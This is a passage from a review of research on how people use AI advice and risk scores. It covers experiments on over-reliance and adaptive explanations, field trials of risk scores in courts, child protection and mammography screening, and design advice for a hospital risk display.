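- a button that people could click to see the recommendation and explanation

The software sorted the decisions into 64 situations. These depended on the topic of the question, whether the AI was right, how much the person knew at the start, how well they had done on that topic so far, and whether they scored high or low on Need for Cognition. For each situation, it estimated how much reward each kind of help would bring. The reward was

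reward = (1 − λ) × (right answer now) + λ × (right answer later, without help)

where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. With λ set to 0, the software cares only about the current decision. With λ set to 1, it cares only about what people learn. There were 64 situations and four kinds of help, so the 3,408 decisions in the data gave an average of only about 13 for each combination.

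The system optimized for accuracy mostly gave a recommendation when the AI was right and no help when the AI was wrong. It also often kept wrong advice from people who scored low on Need for Cognition by giving them a button they had to click to see it. They clicked only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for high scorers.

This system beat the fixed designs and helped some groups do better than either people or the AI alone. In the first experiment, high scorers using it were right 75% of the time, compared with 59% for people alone and 71% for the AI alone. In the second, low scorers using it were right 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI alone.

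The researchers gave the system information about whether the AI was right, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. A real system would have to rely on something like the AI's confidence, which can be badly calibrated. Even though the system had perfect information, people did much worse than they could have. If the high scorers in the first experiment had accepted every correct recommendation and been right 59% of the time on the rest, they would have scored about 88%.

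The system meant to improve learning was less successful. In the first experiment, low scorers learned more from it than from the system meant to improve accuracy, but no more than when they got a recommendation and explanation every time. In the second experiment, which had more test questions and fewer chances to learn, learning did not differ significantly between the trained systems.

An adaptive system can also respond to how a person behaves. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, mentions one that uses test questions to estimate how much someone relies on the AI, then intervenes more with those who rely on it heavily. In the same article, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva predicts that doctors and judges may put up with steps that slow them down, but that people making routine decisions will usually abandon a tool that demands effort. If he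 is right, interrupting people only in the cases that need it could determine whether they keep using the tool.

### Information without a recommendation

*Status or Recommendation* (Crocoll and Coury, 1990) tested two kinds of help from an imperfect aid in a simulated air-defense task. The aid identified the type of aircraft for some people (status information) and recommended an action to others. When the aid was wrong, performance dropped more among people who had only recommendations than among those who had only status information. People with status information still have to make the decision, which gives them a chance to notice evidence that contradicts the aid.

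Gajos and Mamykina describe a navigation experiment in which everyone saw their position on a map, but only some also saw arrows showing where to turn. Both groups found their way equally well, but those without arrows learned more about the route.

This led Gajos and Mamykina to test explanations without recommendations in their nutrition experiments. People learned from an explanation alone, but not from a recommendation with an explanation. In the first experiment, people who answered a question without AI, then found out whether they were right and read the same kind of explanation, had a learning score of 0.33, compared with 0.21 for those who saw the explanation alongside a recommendation. The wording of the explanations therefore wasn't the problem.

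People who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from the explanations alone than people who enjoy it less (learning scores of 0.39 and 0.26), so this approach may also widen the gap between the two groups.

The AI in those experiments was always right. The second experiment on adaptive support by Buçinca and colleagues, with 964 people, tested the effect of misleading information. One group got only explanations, and the AI sometimes supported the worse set of exercises. Its explanation was then true but irrelevant. For a man who wants to become more flexible, for example, the explanation might be that running would make him work as hard as he can.

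Among people who scored low on Need for Cognition, those who got only explanations learned more than those who also got recommendations, but they followed the AI more when it was wrong. Both differences were only just statistically significant, and neither appeared among high scorers. Still, this is a problem for the idea that people over-rely on AI because they don't think. These people seem to have thought about the explanations and been misled by them. When there are only two options, a fact in favor of one is almost a recommendation.

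Information may help more when it covers all the options. Zhang and Reicherts describe a study of airline pilots who had to choose where to land after a change of plan. The pilots' main difficulty was collecting information from many sources, so the researchers built a table of nearby airports that updated continuously and highlighted possible problems at each one. Pilots relied less on the AI when it was wrong if they had this table rather than a recommendation, and they took about as long to decide.

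People decided faster only when they had both the table and a recommendation. By the time they saw the recommendation, they knew enough about the airports to judge it without a separate review. This suggests designers don't always have to remove the recommendation, as long as people first get the information they need to assess it. The paper is a short review of its authors' own work and doesn't report how large these effects were.

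### Learning from a comparison

The exercise experiment with 628 people tested whether a better explanation could help them learn while the recommendation stayed on the screen. An ordinary explanation gives the reasons for the AI's choice, while a contrastive explanation shows why that choice is better than a particular alternative, ideally the one the person had in mind.

To guess that alternative, Buçinca and colleagues trained a model on the exercises that laypeople chose without help. They trained a second model on an expert's choices. Each model learned how much weight to give an exercise's intensity, its benefits and the character's preferences. The software then compared the two exercises using the expert's weights, and GPT-4 described the differences in a short text.

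For Natalie, the screen showed that many people would choose resistance training but that the AI suggested pilates. The explanation was that resistance training might build more muscle, but pilates would do more for her flexibility. It left out everything the two exercises had in common.

Participants answered five questions without help, then 14 with the kind of help their group received, then five more without help. The table shows their scores on the last five, adjusted for their scores on the first five, and how often they followed the AI's wrong suggestions.

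| What the AI explained | Right afterward, without help | Followed wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Only its own suggestion | 39% | 58% |
| Its suggestion against a likely human choice | 47% | 58% |
| Its suggestion against a random alternative | 41% | 54% |
| Its suggestion against the person's first answer | 43% | 59% |

People learned significantly more from explanations that compared the AI's choice with a likely human choice than from ordinary explanations. While they had the AI's help, the two groups were about equally accurate, at 56% and 58%. Comparisons with a likely human choice didn't teach people significantly more than comparisons with a random alternative. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the software has to predict people's mistakes, and any reasonable comparison may help.

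The gains over people without AI may look somewhat larger than they were, because the researchers removed people who scored below 20% from the groups with AI but apparently not from the group without it. These exclusions don't explain the difference between the two kinds of explanation, because the same rule applied to both of the groups that received them.

Contrastive explanations didn't reduce over-reliance, but the experiment's design gave them little chance to. Whenever the AI's suggestion was wrong, the likely human choice shown on the screen was also wrong, and usually less appealing to people, so even someone who weighed the two carefully would have ended up with a wrong answer. Across all the groups with AI, people were right only 14% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 29% for people who answered the same questions without AI.

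The results are also hard to reconcile with those of Gajos and Mamykina. Their explanations also focused on the one fact that separated two options, yet people didn't learn from them when a recommendation was shown too. The amount of practice may explain the difference. People got help with each fact only once in the nutrition experiments, while the 14 questions in the exercise experiment all involved the same few considerations, giving people many more chances to see how the AI weighed them.

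Neither experiment lasted long enough to show whether people lose skills they already have, and such a loss can go unnoticed while the tool works. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study of accountants who had used software for years to manage a company's fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment. How much skill they had lost became clear only when they no longer had the software.

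## What happened when courts, child protection agencies and clinics introduced risk scores

Most of the experiments described so far lasted an hour or two and had right answers that the researchers knew. Judges, social workers and radiologists who get a risk score at work, by contrast, usually have information that the model lacks. A Colorado social worker, for instance, has just heard the new allegation against a family, while the prediction tool uses only past records. These professionals also have goals besides accurate prediction, so a judge may give a 19-year-old a shorter sentence than a 40-year-old even if the younger defendant is more likely to reoffend.

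Judges also have to think about blame, which tends to fall on them when they release the wrong person. If that person commits a violent crime, the newspapers may report it, but nobody finds out when someone kept in jail would have caused no trouble.

Someone who decides against a risk score may have made a mistake, known something that wasn't in the model's data, or been pursuing another goal. The usual measures of reliance can't distinguish between these cases. Field researchers mostly compare what happens with and without the score instead.

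### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using a risk score when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. The state wanted to keep a large share of low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. Defendants who scored below a cutoff got a recommendation for an alternative punishment, but the judge could ignore it.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below the risk-score cutoff with those just above it, whose cases should otherwise be similar. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges clearly responded to the tool, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative punishment got one.

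The researchers then compared changes over time for defendants who were eligible for a score and those who weren't. Overall incarceration for nonviolent offenses stayed the same, because judges gave more time to people with high scores and less to people with low ones. If the scores had helped judges identify who was dangerous, this shift should have reduced crime. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. The journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), has the same title and also reports no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

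Age partly explains this. Young people reoffend more often, so being young raises a person's risk score. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less to blame. The researchers simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations.

| Effect on young defendants, relative to older ones | What happened | If judges had always followed the tool |
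|---|---|---|
| Chance of incarceration | +4 percentage points | +15 percentage points |
| Sentence length | +12% | +53% |

The judges may have predicted the risk well but decided that it didn't justify imprisoning a teenager. A laboratory study that scored them on predicting crime would still count most of this gap as under-reliance. If the judges did have other goals, earlier researchers who calculated large gains from replacing judges' predictions with an algorithm's may have mistaken a difference in goals for a lack of skill.

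Stevenson and Doleac also found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. This makes it unlikely that prison cancelled out the benefit of locking up higher-risk defendants by making them more likely to reoffend. Weak predictions are a more plausible part of the explanation. Even a model that the researchers built themselves explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended. Both their model and the official one could still sort many defendants by risk, but it is unclear how much of this the judges already knew.

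Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores changed racial disparities statewide, although they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants relative to white ones. The gap grew in the courts that responded most to the scores. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score.

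### Who takes the blame

Virginia used a separate tool for sex offenses, designed to allow longer sentences for high-risk offenders. It never recommended a shorter sentence, yet sentences for sex offenses fell overall after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover, because they could point to it if the offender committed another crime. In interviews, many judges said that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for them than jailing someone who wouldn't have.

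Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found better evidence for this idea in Kentucky. Bail judges there already had an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to require money for release when the predicted risk was low or moderate. The risk calculation stayed the same, so judges learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation.

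After the policy took effect, lenient decisions rose by about 50% for low-risk and moderate-risk cases, compared with the trend for high-risk ones. The recommendation shouldn't have changed anything if judges used the algorithm only as a source of information. Some of the increase may have come from judges who had ignored the predictions until the policy required judges to consider them. Albright estimates that judges were already using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. On that basis, she attributes a 30% to 40% increase in leniency near the cutoff between moderate and high risk to the recommendation itself. Leniency also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offenses who had no risk factors, even though judges hardly needed an algorithm to see that these people were low-risk.

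Albright argues that the recommendation reduced judges' liability, because whoever designed it would share the blame for a bad outcome. The results are consistent with this, but Albright didn't measure liability or how much blame judges expected. Judges may also have taken the recommendation as a statement of what the state wanted, or found it easier to accept a default than to depart from it. Like the recommendation, the red flags in the veterinary study by Fogliato and colleagues changed decisions while adding almost no information.

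Judges can use a score to justify harsh decisions too. In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large American courts, 44% of the judges doing that work there. They cited risk scores selectively, in ways that made punitive decisions look legitimate. The hearings typically last about five minutes, and the judges have to get through a heavy caseload, protect the public and impose the least restrictive conditions they can. They also expect public criticism if a decision goes badly.

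Interviews can't establish how often this happened, or whether the judges would have decided differently without a score to cite. But other research suggests that fear of blame affects how judges treat scores. Esthappan describes a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which judges became more likely to override the score with a harsher decision after a highly visible event, even though the defendants in front of them were no riskier than before. One example of such an event is the arrest of an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime while on release.

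### A randomized test of a bail score

A problem called selective labels makes it hard to tell whether a score makes bail decisions more accurate. We can see whether someone released without bail is rearrested, but when a judge requires bail, we can't see what that person would have done if released without it.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by randomly choosing the cases in which a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw a risk assessment. To see why this works, take an invented example in which the judge requires bail in 30 of 100 cases with the assessment and 30 of 100 without it. Of the 70 people released without bail in each group, 10 are rearrested in the first group and 14 in the second.

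We don't know how many people in each group would have been rearrested if the judge had released everyone, but random assignment should make the number about the same in both. If it is 30, then 20 of the people required to pay bail in the first group would have been rearrested and 10 would not. Adding those 10 needless bail decisions to the 10 rearrests gives 20 mistakes. The same calculation for the second group gives 28. If the number is 25 instead, the totals become 25 and 33. The difference is still 8, so the researchers can measure the effect of the assessment without knowing how many mistakes the judge made in total.

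The assessment used a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. It combined these scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail. Seeing the assessment didn't make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate, and the error rate hardly changed. Always following the recommendation would have been worse than the judge's own decisions, mainly because more defendants would have been given cash bail unnecessarily. Letting a large language model decide would also have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge.

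One reason for the lack of effect may be that the recommendation seldom changed the judge's decisions. The judge went against it in slightly more than 30% of cases, and seeing it raised agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points. Since the recommendation was usually harsher than the judge's decision when they disagreed, the judge was probably right to ignore much of it. The data are interim, and Grimon and Mills point out that the experiment evaluated only one judge, so the results may not apply to courts where judges predict less well.

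### The Colorado trial

Grimon and Mills ran their trial at the Colorado agency described in the first section. From November 2020 to March 2022, they randomly assigned the families of 4,681 children to two groups. The teams deciding whether to investigate could see the tool's score, from 1 to 20, for one group but not the other. The teams could ignore the score, and they looked it up in at least 73% of decisions.

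The researchers then followed the children through statewide hospital records. They combined six kinds of hospital visit that can point to abuse or neglect, such as injuries and emergency admissions, into an index of harm. Hospital records are a good test because the agency doesn't produce them, whereas the number of later reports to the agency depends on who happens to be watching the family.

The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower among children whose teams had the score. The share of children in the worst 1% of outcomes fell by about 60%. All six kinds of visit became less common:

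| Hospital visits | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma admissions | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injuries | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency room visits | −12% | 0.335 |
| Related to drugs or alcohol | −44% | 0.063 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | −16% | 0.585 |
| Intentional injuries | −34% | 0.142 |

People usually quote the fall in injury admissions, which an earlier version of the paper put at 29% and the February 2026 version puts at 21%. On its own, the 21% fall misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, as the published standard error implies a 95% interval from about 43% fewer admissions to 2% more. The combined index gives stronger evidence, because a shift in the same direction across six measures is less likely to be due to chance than a shift in one, although the six overlap. The trial found no significant effect on later reports to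 the agency or on removals from home, but it was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

### How the score helped when workers didn't follow it

The total number of investigations stayed the same, and a child with a high score was no more likely to get one than before, so the result can't be explained by teams investigating more of the families with high scores.

Teams with the tool chose different children to investigate at a given score. Among children they decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had the tool, which suggests that they were leaving out fewer children in danger. Investigators found an existing injury in about 11% of the children they were sent to see when the team had the tool, compared with 6% when it did not. The largest difference was among children with a score of 20 whom the teams decided not to investigate.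 Their later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and about 0.1 above with it.

Grimon and Mills think the score drew the workers' attention to things it didn't cover. The tool summarized a family's history, which workers previously had to piece together from the records, and it didn't use the new allegation. Teams with the score mentioned siblings or custody in their meeting notes about 4 percentage points more often. They also used more words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", which suggests they were comparing the current allegation with the family's past. Nearly all the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, such as those whose notes contained a question mark or a word like "unclear".

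This would also explain why teams didn't simply investigate the families with the highest scores. The score predicts how likely a removal is, not how much good another visit would do. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had already had an investigation in the previous year. Another visit may do little for a family that social workers know well, but a lot for one with a middling score and a violent new partner in the home.

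The evidence from the notes is only suggestive. The researchers chose the groups of words themselves, the changes were small, and a team can think about custody without writing it down. The trial does help with one of the problems Jessica Hullman raised about forcing studies, that any interruption might improve decisions. Teams in the comparison group also regularly opened the tool and wrote down "No Score", although nobody required them to, so the pause was probably similar in both groups. But Grimon and Mills can't rule out that seeing a number, whatever its value, reminded people to consider the family's history.

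The results on race are the most uncertain. Without the tool, Black children with below-average scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores, a gap that nearly disappeared when the tool was used. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Gaps in harm between groups of children shrank by an estimated 50% to 80%, but these changes weren't statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, but this came from an error in how the statistical software handled the test.

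### The reply to Buçinca and colleagues

Buçinca and colleagues argued in a 2022 position paper that tools built around an end prediction rarely lead to complementarity, in which a person and an AI together make better decisions than either would alone. Grimon and Mills replied that complementarity "may not be as 'elusive' as feared".

Supporting this claim requires evidence that teams with the score did better than teams without it and better than the score alone. The trial tested the first comparison but couldn't test the second. State law requires an investigation for some allegations and forbids one for others, whatever the score, so no agency could decide cases by the score alone.

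Grimon and Mills estimated the second comparison instead. They ranked children in the comparison group by score and supposed that the agency had investigated the top 30%, the same share that it actually investigated. They assumed that children outside the top 30% whom the teams had sent an investigator to see would have been no worse off without the visit, which favors the algorithm. For children in the top 30% whom the teams had not investigated, they tried a range of assumptions about how much an investigation helps.

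Even with the favorable assumption, the teams with the score did slightly better than the score alone, unless an investigation helps far more than seems realistic, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial therefore gives fairly good evidence that the score helped the teams, and weaker evidence that the teams improved on the score. Relying on the score alone would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families than the teams did.

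The 2022 paper counts risk scores as end predictions, and on that reading the trial is a counterexample to the claim in the paper's title. But the trial is more consistent with the paper's advice, because the Colorado teams treated the score as one piece of information and made the decision themselves.

### Other child protection agencies

Douglas County, also in Colorado, had tried a similar tool earlier. Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025), in *Algorithms and Decision-making*, evaluated it in a randomized trial. Grimon and Mills, describing an earlier version of the study, report that the score slightly shortened discussions and somewhat changed investigation rates. They add that the pandemic disrupted the trial and left it too small to detect effects on children.

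Recordings of the meetings help explain why little changed. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzed transcripts covering 207 reports of maltreatment, including some from teams that had the score. Workers welcomed scores that matched what they already thought. They ignored scores in the middle of the range, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". When a score surprised them, they usually explained it away, for example by saying the tool gave too much weight to old reports or did not account for services the family was already getting.

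Some of these objections were sound, because the tool didn't use the new allegation. But workers raised them only against scores they disagreed with. The researchers found just two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and reexamined some unexplained cuts.

The two Colorado counties used similar tools and both relied on small teams, but one difference was when the teams saw the score. In Douglas County, they were supposed to discuss the case and reach an assessment first. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, someone read out the score before the discussion, so it could affect what the team talked about. In laboratory experiments, answering before seeing advice protects people from wrong advice but also makes them cling to their own answers. The Douglas County teams seem to have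 clung to their own assessments too.

In a third study, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) ran a randomized trial with 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors used the score to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. When supervisors had the score, children at the highest predicted risk were more likely to enter foster care or receive services, and little changed for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

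In Northampton County, unlike in Colorado, access to the score led to more intervention for the children it ranked highest. The outcome measure is less convincing. Later reports could fall partly because children in foster care no longer live with the parents someone had reported, whether or not the children are better off. Foster care can also harm children, and a count of reports wouldn't measure that harm.

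*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied everyday use over a longer period in a large county in the western United States. Because of a technical limitation, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. The researchers compared the two using about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. With the score available, teams investigated fewer low-risk cases and used a less intrusive kind of investigation for more of those they did investigate. Nothing changed for higher-risk cases. The effects were small and faded after the first months.

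Here too, fear of blame may have shaped how people used the score. A low score could make it safer to close a case, as it perhaps did for Virginia's judges. But in Douglas County, according to Eiermann and colleagues, the score made teams more cautious. They investigated slightly more high-risk cases and no fewer low-risk ones, possibly because they worried most about missing a child in danger.

Vaithianathan's group also developed the tools used in both Colorado trials, so much of this evidence comes from a small circle of people and closely related software. That doesn't make the findings wrong, and the western study reports modest effects that don't make such tools look good.

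### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists examine every screening mammogram. In a randomized trial of about 106,000 women, an AI system scored half of the mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk before radiologists read them. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the system also marked suspicious areas on examinations with high scores.

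This risk score was used differently from those in the courts. It determined how much human attention a mammogram got, and a radiologist still decided whether to call the woman back. If a tenth of examinations score 10 and are read twice, and the rest are read once, then 100 examinations need 110 readings instead of 200, a cut of 45%. In the trial's interim results, the actual cut was 44%.

Gommers and colleagues published the final results in The Lancet in January 2026. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and caused no more false alarms. Doctors diagnosed the remaining cancers, called interval cancers, between screenings. These were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

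The interval cancers matter because a screening program can raise the share of cancers it finds without helping anyone. Suppose ordinary screening finds 74 of 100 cancers. If AI finds those 74 plus 30 that grow too slowly to ever cause symptoms, and still misses the same 26, the detection rate rises from 74% to 80%. The drop in interval cancers is some evidence that the AI also found dangerous tumors, but the trial can't show how many.

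The study also doesn't show which part of the system helped, because the women in the AI group got the routing, the scores and the marks together. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists were no more accurate on average when they saw an AI's probability. The marks may be more useful than a probability because they show a radiologist where to look, and the radiologist can check a suspicious spot by looking at it again.

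### Which conditions went with benefit

Five of these studies measured whether decisions or outcomes got better:

| Setting | What people saw | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia sentencing | A score and a recommendation | No detectable fall in reoffending |
| Dane County bail | Scores and a recommendation | No significant change in the judge's error rate |
| Colorado child protection | A score, before the team discussed the case | Less harm in hospital records |
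| Northampton County child protection | A score alongside the case records | Fewer later reports of maltreatment |
| Swedish mammography | A score and marks, with a second reader for the highest scores | More cancers found, no more false alarms |

Both of the tools with a recommendation were used in courts, so the table can't show whether they did worse than the scores because they made recommendations or because of something about courts.

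Shared goals may be a better explanation. Radiologists read mammograms to find cancer, and the software that scores them is designed to detect it. Social workers want to prevent harm, and the Colorado score predicted hospital visits for harm fairly well even though its developers had trained it to predict removals. Virginia's judges, however, had reasons for leniency that the score counted as reasons for prison. When professionals have goals that a score doesn't reflect, a more accurate prediction won't necessarily change their decisions, and perhaps it shouldn't.

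The second condition, which Grimon and Mills emphasize, is that people have their own information and know what the model leaves out. In Colorado, the workers knew that the tool covered only history. This fits what Vaccaro and colleagues found, that combinations of people and AI do best when the people are better at the task than the AI. Having such knowledge can't be enough by itself, because the judge in Dane County had information that the assessment lacked, and the workers in Douglas County knew that their tool ignored the new allegation.

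Grimon and Mills also suggest that working in teams helped. They found that equity improved more on some measures when bigger teams used the tool, but they caution that team size may not have been random. Douglas County also used teams but saw little benefit.

None of this is much more than informed guessing, because there are only a handful of settings, and they differ in the decision, the people, the quality of the model, the law and the outcome measured. Nobody assigned these conditions at random. The contrast between success and failure is also less sharp than it looks in the table. The reduction in injuries in Colorado could be close to zero, and the studies that found no effect could have missed a modest benefit.

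The effects of risk scores may fade over time, and the child protection trials lasted only 14 and 17 months. In Virginia and in the western county, people used the scores less or responded to them less as the novelty wore off. In Colorado, the benefit was about the same for children referred in each of the first three quarters of the trial. It seemed to disappear for children referred in the last quarter, but they had little time to appear in hospital records before the trial ended, so the decline may not be real.

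The two Colorado counties come closest to a fair comparison because their tools and teams were so similar. But the Douglas County trial was too small to show whether children fared better, so the difference between the counties may not be real. An agency could test whether timing matters by randomly assigning teams to see the score before or after they discuss a case, then following the children through hospital records.

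## Designing a risk display

A hypothetical hospital uses software to predict which patients will soon return. Before a patient goes home, a nurse opens the record, sees a red box with the words "High risk, 87", and decides whether to book a home visit. The 87 means that the patient scored higher than 87% of recent patients. Nothing on the screen explains this, so a new nurse could easily think the patient has an 87% chance of some unstated outcome.

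Researchers have tested many of the options for improving this display separately, usually on other tasks. I know of no test that combines them all, so the hospital should treat the redesigned display as a first draft.

### Whether to show a number at all

A number is worth showing if it can change the decision and the user knows things that the software doesn't. If every patient above a certain risk gets a visit whatever the nurse thinks, the software can print a list of those patients. If the nurse already knows who is in danger, the score only adds work. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) note in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that clinicians often complain about tools that flag irrelevant cases or patients they are already worried about. They suggest treating a screen as separate pieces of information, each of which should help with some part of the decision.

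A designer could also leave out the prediction and only summarize the patient's record. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, compared a summary alone with a summary and a recommendation. They gave 35 clinicians 12 simulated cases of injured children and a limited time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Clinicians were more likely to decide correctly with the summary and the recommendation than with no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. The summary alone made no significant difference. But the two kinds of help didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that adding the recommendation helped. Some clinicians liked having the recommendations as a check on their decisions, while others thought they lacked nuance and could bias them.

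The support for showing a score is therefore mixed, as it was in the field trials, where scores seemed to help child protection teams but not judges. In the invented hospital, the nurse knows whether anyone can help the patient at home, which is information the software lacks. That is a fairly good reason to show the number and let the nurse weigh it.

### Which event, and over what period

The next step is to replace the rank with the probability of a defined event. The hospital looks up 400 patients from before it offered home visits who had similar scores, and finds that 104 of them made an unplanned return within 30 days. The display can now show "Unplanned return to the hospital within 30 days: 26%".

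The case for this change is strong, although it rests more on logic than on experiments. A nurse can't weigh a risk without knowing what it is a risk of, and one who sees 87 may think the danger is more than three times as high as it is. The main drawback is that the hospital has to keep checking the percentage against new outcomes.

The predicted event should also be closely related to the user's decision. A nurse deciding whether to visit a patient would ideally know how much the visit would lower that patient's risk. The reduction can be small even when the risk is high. Sivaraman and colleagues partly provide this kind of information in one of the screens they built for doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor selects a treatment plan and sees the patient's risk of needing a second-line drug under that plan.

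A designer who shows a risk for each option needs evidence of how each option affects that risk, preferably from a randomized trial. If nurses mostly visited the sickest patients in the past, a model trained on those records could predict a higher risk with a visit than without one, even if visits lower risk.

### What to compare it with

The nurse also needs to know whether 26% is unusual, so the display should also show the average for all the hospital's patients, which is 12%. It should give both figures rather than say "twice the average", which may sound more alarming. The comparison adds one line of text and may have little effect. *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (2026) cites a study in which comparisons like this didn't change how people saw their risk of a disease, how they felt about it or which treatment they intended to choose.

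A more useful comparison is with the decision threshold, the risk above which acting is better than not acting. Suppose a missed case (a patient who comes back after getting no visit) costs four times as much as a needless visit, and correct decisions cost nothing. Count a needless visit as 1 unit. For a patient with risk p, the expected costs are

cost of not visiting = 4 × p

cost of visiting = 1 × (1 − p)

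Visiting is better when 4p is greater than 1 − p, which happens when p is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The table shows the same calculation for groups of 100 patients.

| Risk | Cost of visiting nobody | Cost of visiting all 100 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 90 | Don't visit |
| 20% | 80 | 80 | Tie |
| 26% | 104 | 74 | Visit |
| 40% | 160 | 60 | Visit |
| 50% | 200 | 50 | Visit |

Suppose the designer replaces the 87 with 26% but uses a standard color scale on which red starts at 50%. The patient's box changes from red to green, although the nurse should probably visit this patient. Patients with a 40% risk also get a green box, and leaving 100 of them without a visit leads to a loss of 160 units, compared with 60 if they are all visited. Although the percentage is accurate, the color would steer nurses toward the wrong decision for every patient with a risk between 20% and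 50%.

A red band starting at 50% would make sense only if a missed case were no worse than a needless visit. More generally, a line at risk t implies that a missed case is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a needless action, so a line at 10% implies that it is nine times as bad. An agency can use this formula to work out the ratio its existing labels imply, and then ask whether people agree with it.

The hospital has to get the inputs to this calculation right. The figure of four should already allow for visits that don't work. If it doesn't, and visits prevent only half of the returns, a visit to someone who would have come back saves 2 units on average instead of 4. The threshold then rises to 1/(1 + 2), or 33%, and the patient with a 26% risk no longer qualifies. The inputs also involve value judgments, such as how bad a return to the hospital is for the patient. The hospital's managers, clinicians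 and patients should make those judgments. Otherwise, a software company makes them by default when it picks a color scale.

Showing the threshold may sway nurses more than it informs them, as the recommendation did with Kentucky's judges and the red flags did with veterinary radiologists. I would still show it here, in words and without red, because otherwise each nurse would have to guess where it is. An agency should leave it out if it can't agree on how to weigh the consequences, or if its staff make several different decisions with the same score.

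### How to show uncertainty

A risk of 26% already expresses uncertainty about whether this patient will come back, so adding "confidence: 85%" beside it would probably confuse people. But the 26% is itself estimated from 400 past patients, and the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 30%. That whole range is above the 20% decision threshold, so seeing it wouldn't change the decision, and the designer can put it on a second screen.

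If the 26% came from 13 returns among only 50 past patients, the range would be about 16% to 40%. Visiting might then be the wrong choice, so the nurse should see the range on the main screen. This rule keeps the display short, but it is only a proposal that the experiments on confidence displays don't test. They also give little reason to expect a large benefit from any display of uncertainty.

Telling the nurse what information is missing may be more useful than showing her a range, because she then knows what to look for. If the model didn't have this week's kidney test, she can find the result, or at least trust the score less.

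Pictures are another option, particularly for patients. Research summarized in *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* suggests that rows of small figures may suit older people and people less comfortable with numbers, but that they can also make people overestimate a risk. A percentage is probably enough for a nurse who reads dozens of these screens a week.

### When to reveal it

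The nurse may give a score too much weight if she sees it before deciding, or too little if she sees it afterward. The experiments conflict on which problem is worse, but the contrast between the two Colorado counties slightly favors showing the score first.

Time pressure makes it harder to choose when to show the AI's prediction. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two experiments in which people with less time stayed closer to whatever came first, which was the AI's prediction in one experiment and their own answer in the other. In a third, people under time pressure answered faster when they saw the AI's recommendation before deciding than when they saw it afterward, and were about as accurate. None of the three experiments tested experts.

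A compromise is to have the nurse write down her main concerns about the patient, but no decision, before the score appears. She would then have thought about the case without having an answer to defend. The teams in the more successful Colorado trial did something similar, but that is weak evidence because nobody has compared this approach with the alternatives. Writing down the concerns might take a minute per patient, and after a few months nurses may start typing the same words every time.

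People also need to see the score before they decide. A nurse who sees it after booking the visits and sending the patient home can't do much with it.

### What the user can check

The display should give the nurse facts she can verify, not weights such as +0.21. She can check "three hospital stays since March" in seconds, especially if it links to the record, and she may notice that one of the stays belongs to another patient with the same name.

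The display should also list what the model left out, such as whether the patient lives alone. This kind of knowledge may have helped the social workers in Colorado. The list might also reduce the extra weight people give to anything expressed as a number, since the nurse would see the other considerations right next to the 26%. I don't know of any test of this.

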